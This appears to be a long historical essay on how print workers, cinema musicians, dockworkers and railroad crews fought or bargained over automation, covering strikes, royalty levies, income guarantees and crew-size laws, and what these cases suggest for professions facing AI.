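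In early September 1985 somebody smuggled out a trial copy of the Sun that EETPU members had printed at Wapping. One group of press workers rejected an immediate 24-hour strike by 520 votes to 306. In the talks that followed, News International demanded complete control over staffing and technology and an end to closed shops and strikes. In January 1986 Murdoch told the unions to expect at least 4,000 redundancies. SOGAT members voted to strike by 3,534 to 52 and NGA members by 843 to 117. The strike began on January 24, and the next day the company dismissed all 5,500 strikers.

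British law made dismissing the strikers cheaper than laying them off. News International's lawyers had advised that it could avoid redundancy payments if it dismissed everyone who took part in a strike. Changes to the law in the early 1980s had also made most secondary action (industrial action against firms other than the workers' own employer) unlawful. The printers needed such action because they could no longer stop the presses and had to try to stop the newspapers from reaching the shops. Railway unions had promised to help, but News International switched to trucks. SOGAT told its members at newspaper wholesalers to refuse to handle the company's titles, and in February the High Court found the union in contempt, fined it £25,000 and seized its assets.

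Mass picketing badly delayed the trucks in the first weeks, until the police sent enough officers to get them out on time. By the end, police had made 1,262 arrests and recorded 410 injuries to officers, according to Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)*. Both unions gave up in February 1987. Many other newspaper employers then stopped recognizing them, according to lecture slides by Blissett (2016).

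Historians disagree about whether the printers could have won the dispute. Several think they could not have, given the new technology and a hostile government. Blissett, a former union official, puts more weight on personal hatreds among the unions' leaders, which he argues kept them from striking in September 1985, before Wapping was ready. Murdoch was heavily exposed financially in the United States at the time, and the editor of the Sunday Times later agreed that the company could not have withstood a stoppage of more than a few days. Managers told Blissett that a strike then would have led the company to recognize the unions and transfer production staff to Wapping.

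This evidence comes largely from people recalling old quarrels, but the claim about timing is plausible, because in September the company still needed the printers to publish its papers. A strike then might have won press workers a place at the new plant. It is less likely to have secured lasting work for the compositors, since journalists could now do the typing themselves. At best, the compositors could probably have hoped for a guarantee like the one in New York.

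## Musicians and recorded sound, 1927 to 1948

Cinema musicians lost their work much faster than compositors did. Silent films needed live accompaniment, and in 1926 US movie theaters employed 22,000 players (Leiter 1953, *The Musicians and Petrillo*). They made up nearly a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union for the whole trade. That year Warner Brothers introduced a system that played a record in time with the film, and other studios soon followed. By 1934 theaters employed about 4,100 musicians.

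Fifteen players at $60 a week cost a theater owner $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large theater cost at most $15,000. Leaving aside running costs, the equipment paid for itself in about four months. Cinema attendance grew quickly, reaching 90 million a week in 1930, according to *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, a history from Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch. Growth in demand had rescued the compositors after 1897, but it didn't help the musicians, because one recording served every theater that showed the film and the studios needed only about 200 players to make the recordings.

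Contracts delayed the losses. Many orchestras had agreements that ran for several years, and in 1927 musicians in St. Louis struck and won seven weeks' full pay for not playing. In 1929 theaters still employed more than 19,000 musicians and paid them almost $1 million a week. A year later they employed fewer than 14,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, quoted in *The Birth of the Talkies*, estimated that sound film displaced 9,885 theater musicians in two years, about half the total. The Depression then made other work scarce. In 1931 the AFM's president, Joseph Weber, admitted that a musicians' strike could no longer close a single theater.

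Projectionists gained from sound film, since no theater could show it without them. According to *Labor Troubles*, one Minneapolis theater settled a dispute by paying each projectionist $150 a week and adding a second operator to every shift.

### The campaign against "canned music"

Some AFM locals, led by St. Louis, wanted members to stop recording for films. Weber refused because he thought no union could block a technology permanently, and he feared the studios would offer guaranteed salaries to players who left the union. The fear was reasonable, because the studios needed few musicians and were paying them $500 a week.

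Weber tried persuasion instead, and from late 1929 the union bought advertising in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. The advertisements, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, showed a sinister robot musician and asked the public to demand human players. The union argued that recorded music debased the art, and avoided talk of workers against machines. More than three million people sent in coupons to join its Music Defense League. Leiter puts the campaign's cost at nearly $1 million over two years.

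The campaign failed because the three million people who signed the coupons disliked recorded sound but kept buying tickets. Joining the league was free and committed nobody to anything. When a New York newspaper asked six people about it, five said they would prefer to have the orchestras back, but a theater owner had no reason to pay for an orchestra unless audiences stayed away without one. Recorded sound was also improving. Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the job losses a little, though this is hard to verify. Pickets in 1936 and 1937, and a sit-in at a New York theater, won no lasting jobs either.

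### The recording ban, 1942 to 1944

James Petrillo, who ran the Chicago local, replaced Weber in 1940. He wanted to withhold the recordings themselves. In a speech quoted by Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*, he argued that, unlike the iceman, who had not built the refrigerator, a musician who made a record was building the machine that would take his job. Actors later made a similar case for consent and payment when studios use digital replicas of them.

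By then Petrillo's main target was radio. Stations filled much of their airtime with records, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1940 that musicians had no right to stop stations from playing a record once it had been sold. The union had earlier persuaded the networks and their affiliated stations to spend an extra $2 million a year on staff musicians, but the Justice Department advised that the agreements were illegal, and they lapsed in 1940. Many stations employed no musicians who could strike, but all of them depended on records that union members made. Petrillo first brought the main holdouts, the concert soloists and the Boston Symphony Orchestra, into the union, so that record companies would have few skilled players left to hire.

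In June 1942 James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), notified the record companies that members would stop making records and transcriptions (discs produced for radio stations) on August 1. Members still played in public and on live radio, and they recorded for the armed forces. Petrillo told the union's 1942 convention that recording could resume if the companies guaranteed that only households and the armed forces would use the records, and that he would drop the ban if President Roosevelt asked. But he admitted to a Senate committee in January 1943 that he had made no demand of the companies before calling the ban, according to a bulletin from the broadcasters' trade association, the NAB (1943). In February the union proposed a fee on every record for a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies replied that they would not pay for musicians they had never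 employed.

The record companies could hold out for a while. They had used the weeks of notice to stockpile recordings, and they reissued old ones. The war had cut off most imports of shellac, the resin used in records, so they could not have pressed as many discs as usual anyway. They also recorded singers without instruments. In July 1943 Bing Crosby had a hit backed only by a choir, and Frank Sinatra and others copied him until Petrillo warned the singers to stop (DownBeat, 2024). An attempt to record in Cuba and Mexico did not break the strike, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which administers today's version of the levy. The British musicians' union supported the strike by blocking exports of records to the United States.

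Decca gave in first, on September 30, 1943. It had no other business to provide income, whereas RCA Victor and Columbia belonged to companies that owned profitable radio networks. Those two also had more to lose by agreeing, since a union that won a fee on records might next demand one from the networks. Smaller companies followed Decca within weeks, and more than 110 had accepted the terms by November 1944, according to the union's journal, International Musician (1944).

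The federal government tried repeatedly to end the ban. The Justice Department sued under antitrust law and lost, because the courts treated the ban as a labor dispute. In a 1942 Gallup poll, 73% of the public favored legal action against Petrillo and 12% opposed it. The National War Labor Board, which handled wartime disputes, took up the case in July 1943. In March 1944 a panel of the board recommended that the musicians return to work without a royalty. In June the full board ordered them back but told the companies to negotiate over how much to pay into a fund, and the union refused to return.

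On October 4 Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply. Petrillo refused despite his earlier promise, because most companies had signed by then and he would not give the rest better terms. Roosevelt had already said that he would not seize the industry, since the ban was not unduly hindering the war. Time reported complaints from some Republicans that Roosevelt had sent troops to remove stubborn employers but was humble before a union leader.

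RCA Victor and Columbia signed on November 11, 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began. Competition from Decca probably did more to end the dispute than any official. The government had by then increased the companies' shellac supplies, so Decca was selling large numbers of new songs while RCA Victor and Columbia had none to record. Their performers were also starting to leave. The violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended a long exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor, and others looked likely to follow him. Columbia's president blamed the government for failing to enforce its orders, while an RCA manager told Motion Picture Herald (1944) that the alternative to signing was to abandon the record business.

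### What the levy bought

The contract printed in International Musician (1943) stated that all AFM members had a "continuing interest" in the use of recordings, whether or not they had played on them. For each record sold from a new master, the company paid the union a quarter of a cent if the retail price was 35 cents or less, and half a cent if it was between 35 and 50 cents. The fee rose to five cents on a $2 record and was 2.5% of the price above that. Companies that rented transcriptions to radio stations paid 3% of the revenue. The money went into a union-controlled fund that hired musicians to play free public concerts.

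If a dance band's 50-cent record sold a million copies, the record company would owe the fund $5,000. Between 1947 and 1950 the fund spent about $4.5 million on roughly 450,000 single engagements (one musician playing one event), or about $10 each. At that rate, $5,000 would pay for about 500 engagements, enough for ten musicians to play 50 free dances at schools or veterans' hospitals. The musicians on the record would get their session fee, which from October 1946 was $41.25 for three hours, but no share of the $5,000 unless their local happened to hire them for one of the dances.

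The money therefore went to musicians whom the locals chose. In the first distribution, each local received $10.43 per member, except that the three largest received only $2 for each member beyond the first 5,000. A cinema violinist who lost his job in 1930 and left the union had no claim, and one who stayed had to compete with many part-timers, since only about 32,400 of the union's 216,000 members in 1947 made their whole living from music. Some members complained that their locals gave the work to favorites instead of the unemployed. Audiences also benefited from nearly 19,000 free performances.

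Leiter reports that record prices did not rise, which suggests that the companies absorbed most of the cost, although Petrillo told Motion Picture Herald that the public always pays in the end. A serious flaw in the design was that radio stations paid nothing extra for the records they played. A disc that a station played every day for a year raised no more money than one kept at home. About 80% of records went to homes, 19% to jukeboxes and only 1% to radio stations, so most of the money came from records for home use, to which Petrillo had said he did not object.

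### Congress and the second ban

Newspapers called the levy a private tax. Other unions wanted similar payments. The Screen Cartoonists Guild, for example, was asking Walt Disney Productions for 20% of its rental income from reissued films. But Congress first acted against Petrillo over his dealings with radio stations. In July 1942 he had made NBC cancel broadcasts by the student orchestra of a summer music camp in Interlochen, Michigan. NBC filled the time with its own studio orchestra, so the union gained no jobs and made an enemy of the camp's director, who took his case to Congress. The union was also making stations hire fixed numbers of musicians, and sometimes pay "standby" players who did not perform.

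The Lea Act of April 1946, also known as the Anti-Petrillo Act, passed both houses by wide margins. It made it a crime to force a broadcaster to employ more people than it needed, to pay for work that nobody did, or to pay for the right to use recordings. Petrillo tested the law by demanding that a Chicago station with three musicians hire three more. In *United States v. Petrillo* (1947), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the ban on unneeded employees was too vague to enforce. The trial judge later acquitted Petrillo for lack of evidence, but the union stopped collecting standby fees from radio, and over time stations cut their staff musicians substantially.

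The Lea Act apparently did not prohibit the record levy, though nobody tested this in court. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a general law limiting the power of unions, threatened the levy directly. It required that employers have an equal say with the union in running any welfare fund they paid into, and that the fund benefit only the contributing employers' own workers and their families. The AFM controlled its fund alone and spent the money mostly on people who had never worked for a record company.

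When the contracts expired, Petrillo banned recording again from January 1, 1948. The large companies had prepared enough masters to last for years, except for new hit songs, and foreign and unauthorized recordings were increasing. Still, the ban hurt some of them, and Decca's earnings fell that year, according to Variety (1949). On December 14, the two sides agreed to end the union's control of the levy. The companies would instead pay into a music performance trust fund under an independent trustee. They appointed the first, Samuel Rosenbaum, and the Secretary of Labor would choose his successors. The trust would hire union and non-union musicians to give free public concerts. Because the trustee did not represent the union, the government's lawyers found that the arrangement complied with Taft-Hartley. The companies now paid between 1% and 2.5% of the retail price, or three-quarters of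 a cent on a typical 75-cent record.

### Paying an occupation instead of its displaced members

The levy is one of the few cases in which a union made an industry pay, on each item sold, for work lost to a machine. It cost little to administer because six companies made most US records and already counted their sales. But the sums were small. The first contracts raised $4.5 million over about four years, less than five weeks of theater musicians' wages in 1929. The money paid for about two engagements per union member in three years, which supplemented musicians' incomes but was not enough to live on.

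Musicians have objected that the wrong people got the fund's money. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls Petrillo an enemy of the recording musicians, who lost millions of dollars in wages during the ban and then saw the royalties on their own work go to others. A defender could answer that the recording musicians still had careers and that the fund was meant for those whom records had put out of work, but the fund did not identify those people. Doing so would have been difficult fifteen years after the cinema orchestras disbanded, and a strict rule would have excluded young musicians who never got a first job because of records. The fund was open to newcomers but guaranteed nobody an income. New York's printers later made the opposite choice, a buyout that replaced incomes but only for people already in the trade.

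Any profession seeking a similar levy from AI companies would need similar leverage. The record companies' stockpiles lost value because the public wanted new songs, and the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) controlled nearly every professional who could play them. An AI company can keep selling a model it has already trained, and no union controls the supply of new code or prose. A legislature could impose a levy without a strike, but the profession would need votes to win and keep it. The musicians' levy still exists. The AFM's *SRLA Signatory Packet* (2026), a guide for record labels, instructs them to pay a small percentage of sales and streaming revenue into several funds, and notes that none of this money goes directly to the musicians on a given track.

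## Dockworkers and the container, 1960 to 2026

Dockworkers, also called longshoremen, load and unload ships. Until the 1960s they moved most general cargo by hand, and a ship often spent as long in port as at sea. The shipping container, a steel box that a crane can lift directly between a ship and a truck, made most of that work unnecessary. American dockworkers accepted the container and got far more in return than musicians got for accepting records.

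Dockworkers' leverage comes largely from geography. Record companies could sell old stock during a strike, but a ship that arrives at a closed port can only wait. Other ships queue behind it and containers pile up on shore, so every hour costs more than the one before (Rojas, *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*, 2026). On the West Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) has bargained for almost all the ports together since the 1930s, so a shipper cannot escape a strike in Los Angeles by sailing to Seattle. The employers' association, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), faces competition from ports in Mexico, Canada and the eastern United States, according to its *Crawford Compensation Study July 2022* (2022). This competition does more to limit what the union can demand over the years than to help ships already crossing the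 Pacific when a strike begins.

Even a small group can stop a port. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen who control the terminal gates at Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a contract. They make up 2% of the workers there, but the employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). More than 110 trade associations pressed for a deal, and the two sides announced a tentative one on November 21.

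Dock strikes do so much damage that governments often step in. Under the Taft-Hartley Act, a president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it threatens national health or safety. By 1968 presidents had treated seven disputes on the Atlantic coast as national emergencies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972).

### The West Coast buyout of 1960

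In the 1950s the ILWU's work rules kept many men employed. Most loads could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to come off it, touch the dock and go onto another pallet before loading. Eight men were assigned to each hold, and by custom four rested while the other four worked.

On October 18, 1960, the union gave up most of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers could set the size of loads, within safe limits, wherever the method of work had changed, and no longer had to have cargo handled twice. The minimum crew in the hold became four men, plus two for unloading by hand or four for loading by hand. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) also let employers impose their own staffing for a new method when the union disagreed, and the men had to keep working while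 the dispute went to arbitration. If they stopped in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund that paid the men's benefits.

That fund was worth $29 million. Employers had promised $1.5 million under a trial agreement in 1959 and now added $5 million a year for five and a half years. The contract covered about 17,000 workers in 1962, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), so the fund came to about $1,700 per worker and the yearly contribution to about $294. Over a full-time year of 2,080 hours, that contribution equals 14 cents an hour, less than the ordinary wage raise of 18 cents that July.

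The money bought two kinds of protection. One was an income guarantee for members, which received at least $11 million. If machines or new methods cut the average working time in a port below 140 hours in four weeks, or 35 hours a week, the fund made up the difference at about $2.86 an hour. In a port where the average fell to 120 hours, an eligible man with no other income would receive 20 hours' pay, or $57. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a slump in trade. The $11 million was also too little to cover a very large loss of work, since it would have paid every worker on the coast $57 every four weeks for only about 44 weeks. If the money ran short, the agreement allowed the benefits to shrink.

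Most of the rest paid for retirement. A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension, either as a lump sum at 65 or as $220 a month for three years if he retired at 62 or later. At the basic wage of $2.82 an hour, this was about 80 weeks' pay at 35 hours a week. The $18 million left after the income guarantee could have paid for at most about 2,270 such retirements, and it also had to cover death and disability benefits.

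Employers also promised not to lay off fully registered men because of machines, so their numbers could shrink only by attrition. This promise probably mattered more than the income guarantee, which turned out not to be needed. Cargo grew quickly in the 1960s, and according to Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006), the two sides divided the unspent guarantee money in 1966, at roughly $1,200 a man.

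### Bridges and his critics

Harry Bridges, the ILWU's president, had led the 1934 strike that won the union its power on the docks, and employers considered him a dangerous radical. But he thought the union could only slow the machines, and would get nothing in return for accepting them if it waited. In a 1957 report, the union described its existing policy as guerrilla resistance and asked members whether they would rather sell their consent to mechanization. Containers had barely reached the Pacific ports by then, and employers needed the union's agreement to change almost anything, so Bridges was bargaining at a much better time than the Yorkshire croppers had been.

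FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* argues that the union's agreement with employers traded job security and control of the work for cash bonuses to retiring men. It blames this on the union's political isolation after the main federation of industrial unions expelled it in 1950 on charges of communist domination. The criticism is unfair about security, because the agreement protected registered men from layoffs. It is fairer about control, since employers could now reorganize the work before disputes over the changes were settled. The benefits also favored older men. A 30-year-old would have to work under the new rules for decades and could not collect the $7,920 retirement bonus before the agreement expired in 1966.

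Men without full union status got even less. The industry divided dockworkers into Class A, who were fully registered, and Class B, who were on probation and took the jobs Class A men left. Class B men had no vote in the union, and the fund covered only men who were already fully registered.

Opposition grew when the union renewed the agreement in 1966. According to FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, the new contract lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle but passed because of the vote in San Francisco, where retired members could vote. That account, which is hostile to Bridges, claims that B men would have defeated the contract overwhelmingly if they had voted. We cannot test this, but the vote among working members was clearly much closer than the union's leaders wanted.

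### The strike of 1971

Containers spread rapidly in the late 1960s, and each man moved far more cargo. Dockworkers were losing work in two ways. Inland warehouse workers, mostly members of the Teamsters union, were packing containers that dockworkers thought were theirs to pack. Employers were keeping skilled men, such as crane drivers, as "steady men" who worked for one company. Other members got work through the union's hiring hall, which rotated jobs so that everybody earned about the same. If the best-paid jobs no longer passed through the hall, members would have less in common.

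Members voted 9,317 to 343 to strike, according to Imbagliazzo's *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!*, and about 15,000 walked out on July 1, 1971. Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, finds that younger and more radical members were especially angry because they had not received their "share of the machine." In October, President Nixon obtained an injunction that sent the strikers back to work. They walked out again in January 1972, while Congress prepared a law to force them into arbitration, and settled in February. The two walkouts closed the ports for a total of 134 days.

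The settlement included B men in the income guarantee for the first time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* reports that A men would receive at least 36 hours' pay a week and B men at least 18. Employers' liability was $5.2 million a year. At the new basic hourly wage of $4.70, that would cover the guarantee for about 590 A men with no work, or 4% of the workforce.

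The union did less well on the container. Employers agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port, but in May 1972 a federal judge ruled the tax illegal. A federal board that controlled wages cut the first raise from 72 cents an hour to 42 cents, and members waited until 1974 to get the difference back. An arbitrator let employers keep their steady men but limited how many days each could work. But in 1973 the union won a new promise that the registered workforce would shrink only by attrition.

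### Guaranteed income in New York

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that outsiders had packed. Two years later an arbitration board ordered employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on each ton of containerized cargo.

The larger bargain came in 1965, when New York employers offered eligible men a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work, in return for cutting the standard gang from 20 men to 17 by 1967. Union members rejected the contract, struck and then accepted it within three weeks. In 1969 the New York guarantee rose to 2,080 hours, a full year's work. Boston's guarantee was the same but excluded anyone who had joined the industry after October 1968. Men in Philadelphia and Baltimore got 1,800 hours.

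The New York guarantee was much more generous than the West Coast's. In the year to September 1976 it paid more than $30 million to 5,098 people, according to a 1982 New York Court of Appeals decision (*55 N.Y.2d 11*). Adjusted for inflation, that is about three times the West Coast's yearly contribution in the early 1960s, and New York was only one port. The average payment was about $5,900, but 556 men received the maximum of $16,640 for doing no work. They were 11% of recipients and collected close to a third of the money. Shipping companies, which were saving labor with containers, paid most of the cost through a charge on each ton of cargo.

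These men had to report to a hiring center each working day, wait until employers had filled every job, and take any work they were offered. The arrangement therefore gave a displaced man a reason to remain a dockworker. Employers also offered early pensions, but the West Coast agreement relied much more on paying men to leave.

New York's guarantee also went to some people who had lost very little. Even men who had rushed into the industry shortly before the guarantee began could collect full pay for no work, according to the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report 2011–2012* (2012). The commission, which two states created to fight crime on the docks, often opposed the union. It also reported that the guarantee's successor, a year-end bonus from container royalties, had become a source of money for organized crime. Anyone designing a similar buyout for office workers would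 have to decide early who counts as displaced, or people would have reason to join the occupation to collect the buyout.

The number of jobs fell despite the guarantee. The commission counted more than 35,000 longshoremen in the port in the early 1960s and about 3,200 in 2012. In 1978–79 there were 11,065 longshoremen and cargo checkers, who earned an average of $24,029, including guaranteed income.

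### The 2024 strike and the 2025 contract

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 ILA members struck at 36 ports from Maine to Texas, the union's first coastwide strike since 1977. They wanted a large raise and a ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks. President Biden refused to use the Taft-Hartley Act and publicly urged the shipping companies to raise their offer. The strike came five weeks before a presidential election and lasted three days.

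Employers agreed to raise the top basic wage from $39 an hour to $63 over six years, an increase of 62%. Estimates of the cost vary widely because employers do not publish their payroll. The Journal of Commerce (2024) estimated the added wages at $312 million in the first year and more than $1 billion in each of the last two years. An industry executive quoted by S&P Global put the cost at $3.2 billion a year and expected consumers to pay it.

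The two sides postponed the automation dispute and extended the old contract to January 15, 2025. In December 2024, President-elect Trump met the union's president, Harold Daggett, and said that the savings from automation were far smaller than the harm it did to American dockworkers. The parties reached a deal on January 8, and Daggett credited Trump. Members ratified it in February with almost 99% of the vote.

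Trump's statement probably strengthened the union's position, but the contract banned less than the union had demanded. Like the previous contract, it prohibits full automation, meaning equipment that works without any human interaction. This ban lasts until 2030. The contract still allows partial automation, such as cranes that stack containers by themselves but need a remote operator to lower them onto trucks. Employers can reportedly install more of these cranes if they hire at least one union member for each. The rule doesn't specify how much the new worker must do, and one operator can often supervise several such cranes, so employers may have to keep workers they don't need. The union called the terms full protection against automation, while employers emphasized that they could modernize their ports.

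Dockworkers have also won some legal protection. Congress has barred a federal port grant program from paying for fully automated cargo equipment if the government finds that the equipment would cause a net loss of jobs. The ILA has had support from both a Democratic and a Republican president, which is unusual for an American union, and got it without becoming a reliable part of either party's coalition. It is a good example of how a small, concentrated group can become an anti-automation constituency.

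The ILA has since tried to extend the fight abroad. Daggett wants dockworkers around the world to refuse to handle the ships of companies that automate their terminals, and in November 2025 the ILA met foreign unions in Lisbon to plan a joint campaign. Dockworkers in Australia are also resisting automation and AI, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*. An international boycott would make it harder for a shipping company to avoid one strong union by using other ports. But it would need unions in many countries to accept losses to support one another, and American members who took part could violate their contract's no-strike clause or the federal ban on secondary boycotts.

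### Pay, jobs and productivity

The remaining dockworkers have done very well. Full-time registered workers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. The figure comes from employers, who like to publicize it, and excludes part-time and casual workers. The West Coast income guarantee also still covers registered workers who cannot get full-time work because of technology.

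The record on jobs is more mixed than it looks from New York's numbers. The ILWU's workforce at the Pacific ports fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). But employers recently reported more than 16,400 ILWU members on their payrolls. The two counts may not cover the same people, but growth in Asian trade seems to have replaced most of the jobs that containers removed. The recovery took decades, and the new jobs went to a later generation. The union kept control of those jobs because the cargo still had to cross the same docks. Programmers don't have this advantage, because a company can buy code from anywhere.

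West Coast contracts have been more open to automation than the ILA's, and employers there say automation has let crowded terminals handle more cargo. When opponents appealed against a permit for automated equipment at Pier 400 in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) replied that the union had already accepted automation in its contracts. A 2022 study for the employers found that paid hours had risen at the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. A study for the union that year found that automation was eliminating 572 full-time jobs a year at the ports.

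Evidence from other countries does not clearly support the employers' claims about productivity. McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had operating costs 15% to 35% lower than conventional ones but were 7% to 15% less productive. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. These comparisons are rough because ports differ so much in layout and traffic. If the comparisons are right, the ILA's ban prevents terminal owners from saving some money on labor but does little to slow cargo.

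## Train crews and drivers: jobs defended by safety laws

Railroad unions in the United States have long defended jobs with laws that set a minimum number of people on each train. Few other threatened professions could have won such laws, which rail unions could justify because a short-staffed train might endanger people. Musicians had no such safety argument, and Congress outlawed their staffing demands on broadcasters. Truck and taxi drivers now want similar laws against driverless vehicles.

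These laws are staffing rules, but some may also save lives. A threatened profession could likewise support frontier AI safety laws both to protect jobs and to improve safety, so it helps to know how to tell the two purposes apart.

### The fireman on the diesel locomotive

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the furnace while the engineer drove. A 1907 Arkansas law required both, plus a conductor and three brakemen, on freight trains of more than 25 cars. A second Arkansas law, passed in 1913, required six people for switching work (sorting and assembling trains) in certain cities. Several other states passed similar "full-crew" laws, usually as part of broader railroad safety codes.

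By the late 1950s, diesel engines, which have no furnace for a fireman to feed, had replaced steam. The railroads accused the unions of featherbedding, or making an employer pay for work that nobody needs. The unions answered that firemen still watched the track, passed signals, made repairs on moving trains and took over if the engineer fell ill. They also pointed out that trains had become longer and faster and that more cars were using the crossings.

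The dispute was narrower than the two sides' slogans suggested. A federal court noted in *Bangor & Aroostook Railroad v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen* that everyone accepted that a moving locomotive needed two people in the cab. On passenger trains the second person was the fireman, and the railroads agreed to keep him. On freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab too, so the two sides mostly disagreed about whether the fireman, as a third person, made the train safer.

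Full-crew laws were popular. In 1958, Arkansas voters decisively rejected a proposal to repeal theirs. A railroad spokesman told a Senate committee in 1963 that such laws in 13 states protected 25.9% of firemen's positions in freight and yard service, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co.* (1966). Firemen elsewhere depended on union contracts, and in November 1959 the railroads announced that they would no longer bargain over crew size.

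### The arbitration of 1963

Nearly four years of talks and two presidential panels failed to settle the dispute. In July 1963 President Kennedy warned that a national rail strike was days away. On August 28 Congress passed *Public Law 88-108* (1963), which sent the disputes over firemen and crew size to an arbitration board. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963), this was the first time Congress had imposed arbitration in a peacetime labor dispute. The railroads claimed that firemen and other workers they considered unnecessary were costing them $600 million a year.

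The board had two members from the railroads, two from the unions and three whom Kennedy chose. It issued its award in November, with both union members dissenting. According to the National Mediation Board (1964), the federal agency for railroad disputes, each railroad could list the freight and yard crews on which it considered a fireman unnecessary, and the union could then choose up to 10% of the listed crews in each district that had to keep one. The railroad could eliminate the other listed positions, but it owed severance pay or continued employment to some of the men, depending on their length of service.

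The award also barred railroads from running a yard locomotive without a fireman unless it had a working dead-man control, a device that stops the engine if the engineer lets go. This condition addressed a specific danger, and a railroad could meet it by installing the device instead of hiring a fireman. The board sent the parties back to negotiate the size of the rest of the crew locally, with binding arbitration if they failed to agree.

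The board rejected the strongest claims on both sides. It found no evidence that firemen were paid to do nothing and called that accusation irresponsible. But it thought other employees could keep an adequate lookout in the great majority of cases.

Four of the five unions challenged the law in court and lost. The award took effect for firemen in May 1964 and expired in early 1966. By then the railroads had cut about 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in separation allowances, according to a court opinion published by vLex. That is about $2,000 per job cut. Those who took severance must have received more on average, since some firemen presumably retired or moved to other jobs.

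Full-crew laws survived the award. The Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that Congress had not meant to preempt them, and in 1968 it rejected the railroads' argument that Arkansas's laws were unconstitutional because they did nothing for safety. The evidence was poor on both sides. Accidents increased between 1964 and 1966, while crews were shrinking, but they had already been increasing before the cuts began. The railroads estimated that Arkansas's extra crew members cost them $7.6 million a year in wages, but admitted that the true cost was lower because engineers who worked without a fireman received extra pay. The Court left the safety dispute unresolved and held that legislators, not judges, should decide how much to spend on safety.

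Once a legislature has justified a staffing rule as a safety measure, an employer must do much more than show that the evidence for the rule is weak to get a court to overturn it. Employers can still win in legislatures, as New York's railroads partly did in 1966, when the state repealed two of its three full-crew laws.

The fireman's job lasted for another two decades in a reduced form. A union agreement covering United Transportation Union members hired after July 1972 turned it into a training post for future engineers. By 1985, the last steam engines had been gone for 26 years. That year a presidential board concluded that diesel trains could run safely without firemen and recommended ending the remaining 5,000 or so jobs by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

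### The two-person crew rule

Railroads later removed brakemen too. The typical crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the rest of the train. The unions then began defending the conductor's job.

Train workers gained an argument for two-person crews in July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. Under President Trump, it dropped the proposal in 2019 and tried to preempt state crew laws. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, after states that wanted two-person laws challenged it (FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*).

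The FRA's current rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (April 2024), requires at least two crew members on most trains. Smaller railroads can run one-person trains if they notify the agency and adopt certain precautions, but they can't use this exception to begin carrying hazardous materials with one-person crews. The largest railroads need approval and must submit a risk assessment showing that one person would be as safe as two. The public has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days. The FRA expected its rule to preempt state crew-size laws.

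Railroads and their trade associations sued. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the rule two to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), and the rule remains in force. The majority accepted the FRA's reasons for caution. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, and automatic braking systems do not do everything a conductor does. A former engineer had testified that a child on the track ignored the horn and bell until the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn the child away.

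Judge Elizabeth Branch objected in her dissent that the FRA had not identified any accident caused by having one person on board instead of two. Canadian investigators had not concluded that the one-person crew contributed to the disaster at Lac-Mégantic. The FRA also could not show that crew size was related to the rise in human error. This last objection is strong, because nearly all of the trains involved had at least two people aboard. The majority answered that serious accidents are too rare for an agency to wait for statistical proof.

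The two judges in the majority and the dissenter also disagreed about costs. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork. It left out wages because the largest railroads already use two-person crews on their main lines. But those railroads presumably fought the rule because they hoped to use one person later, and the wages they must keep paying are the rule's main cost to them and its main benefit to conductors.

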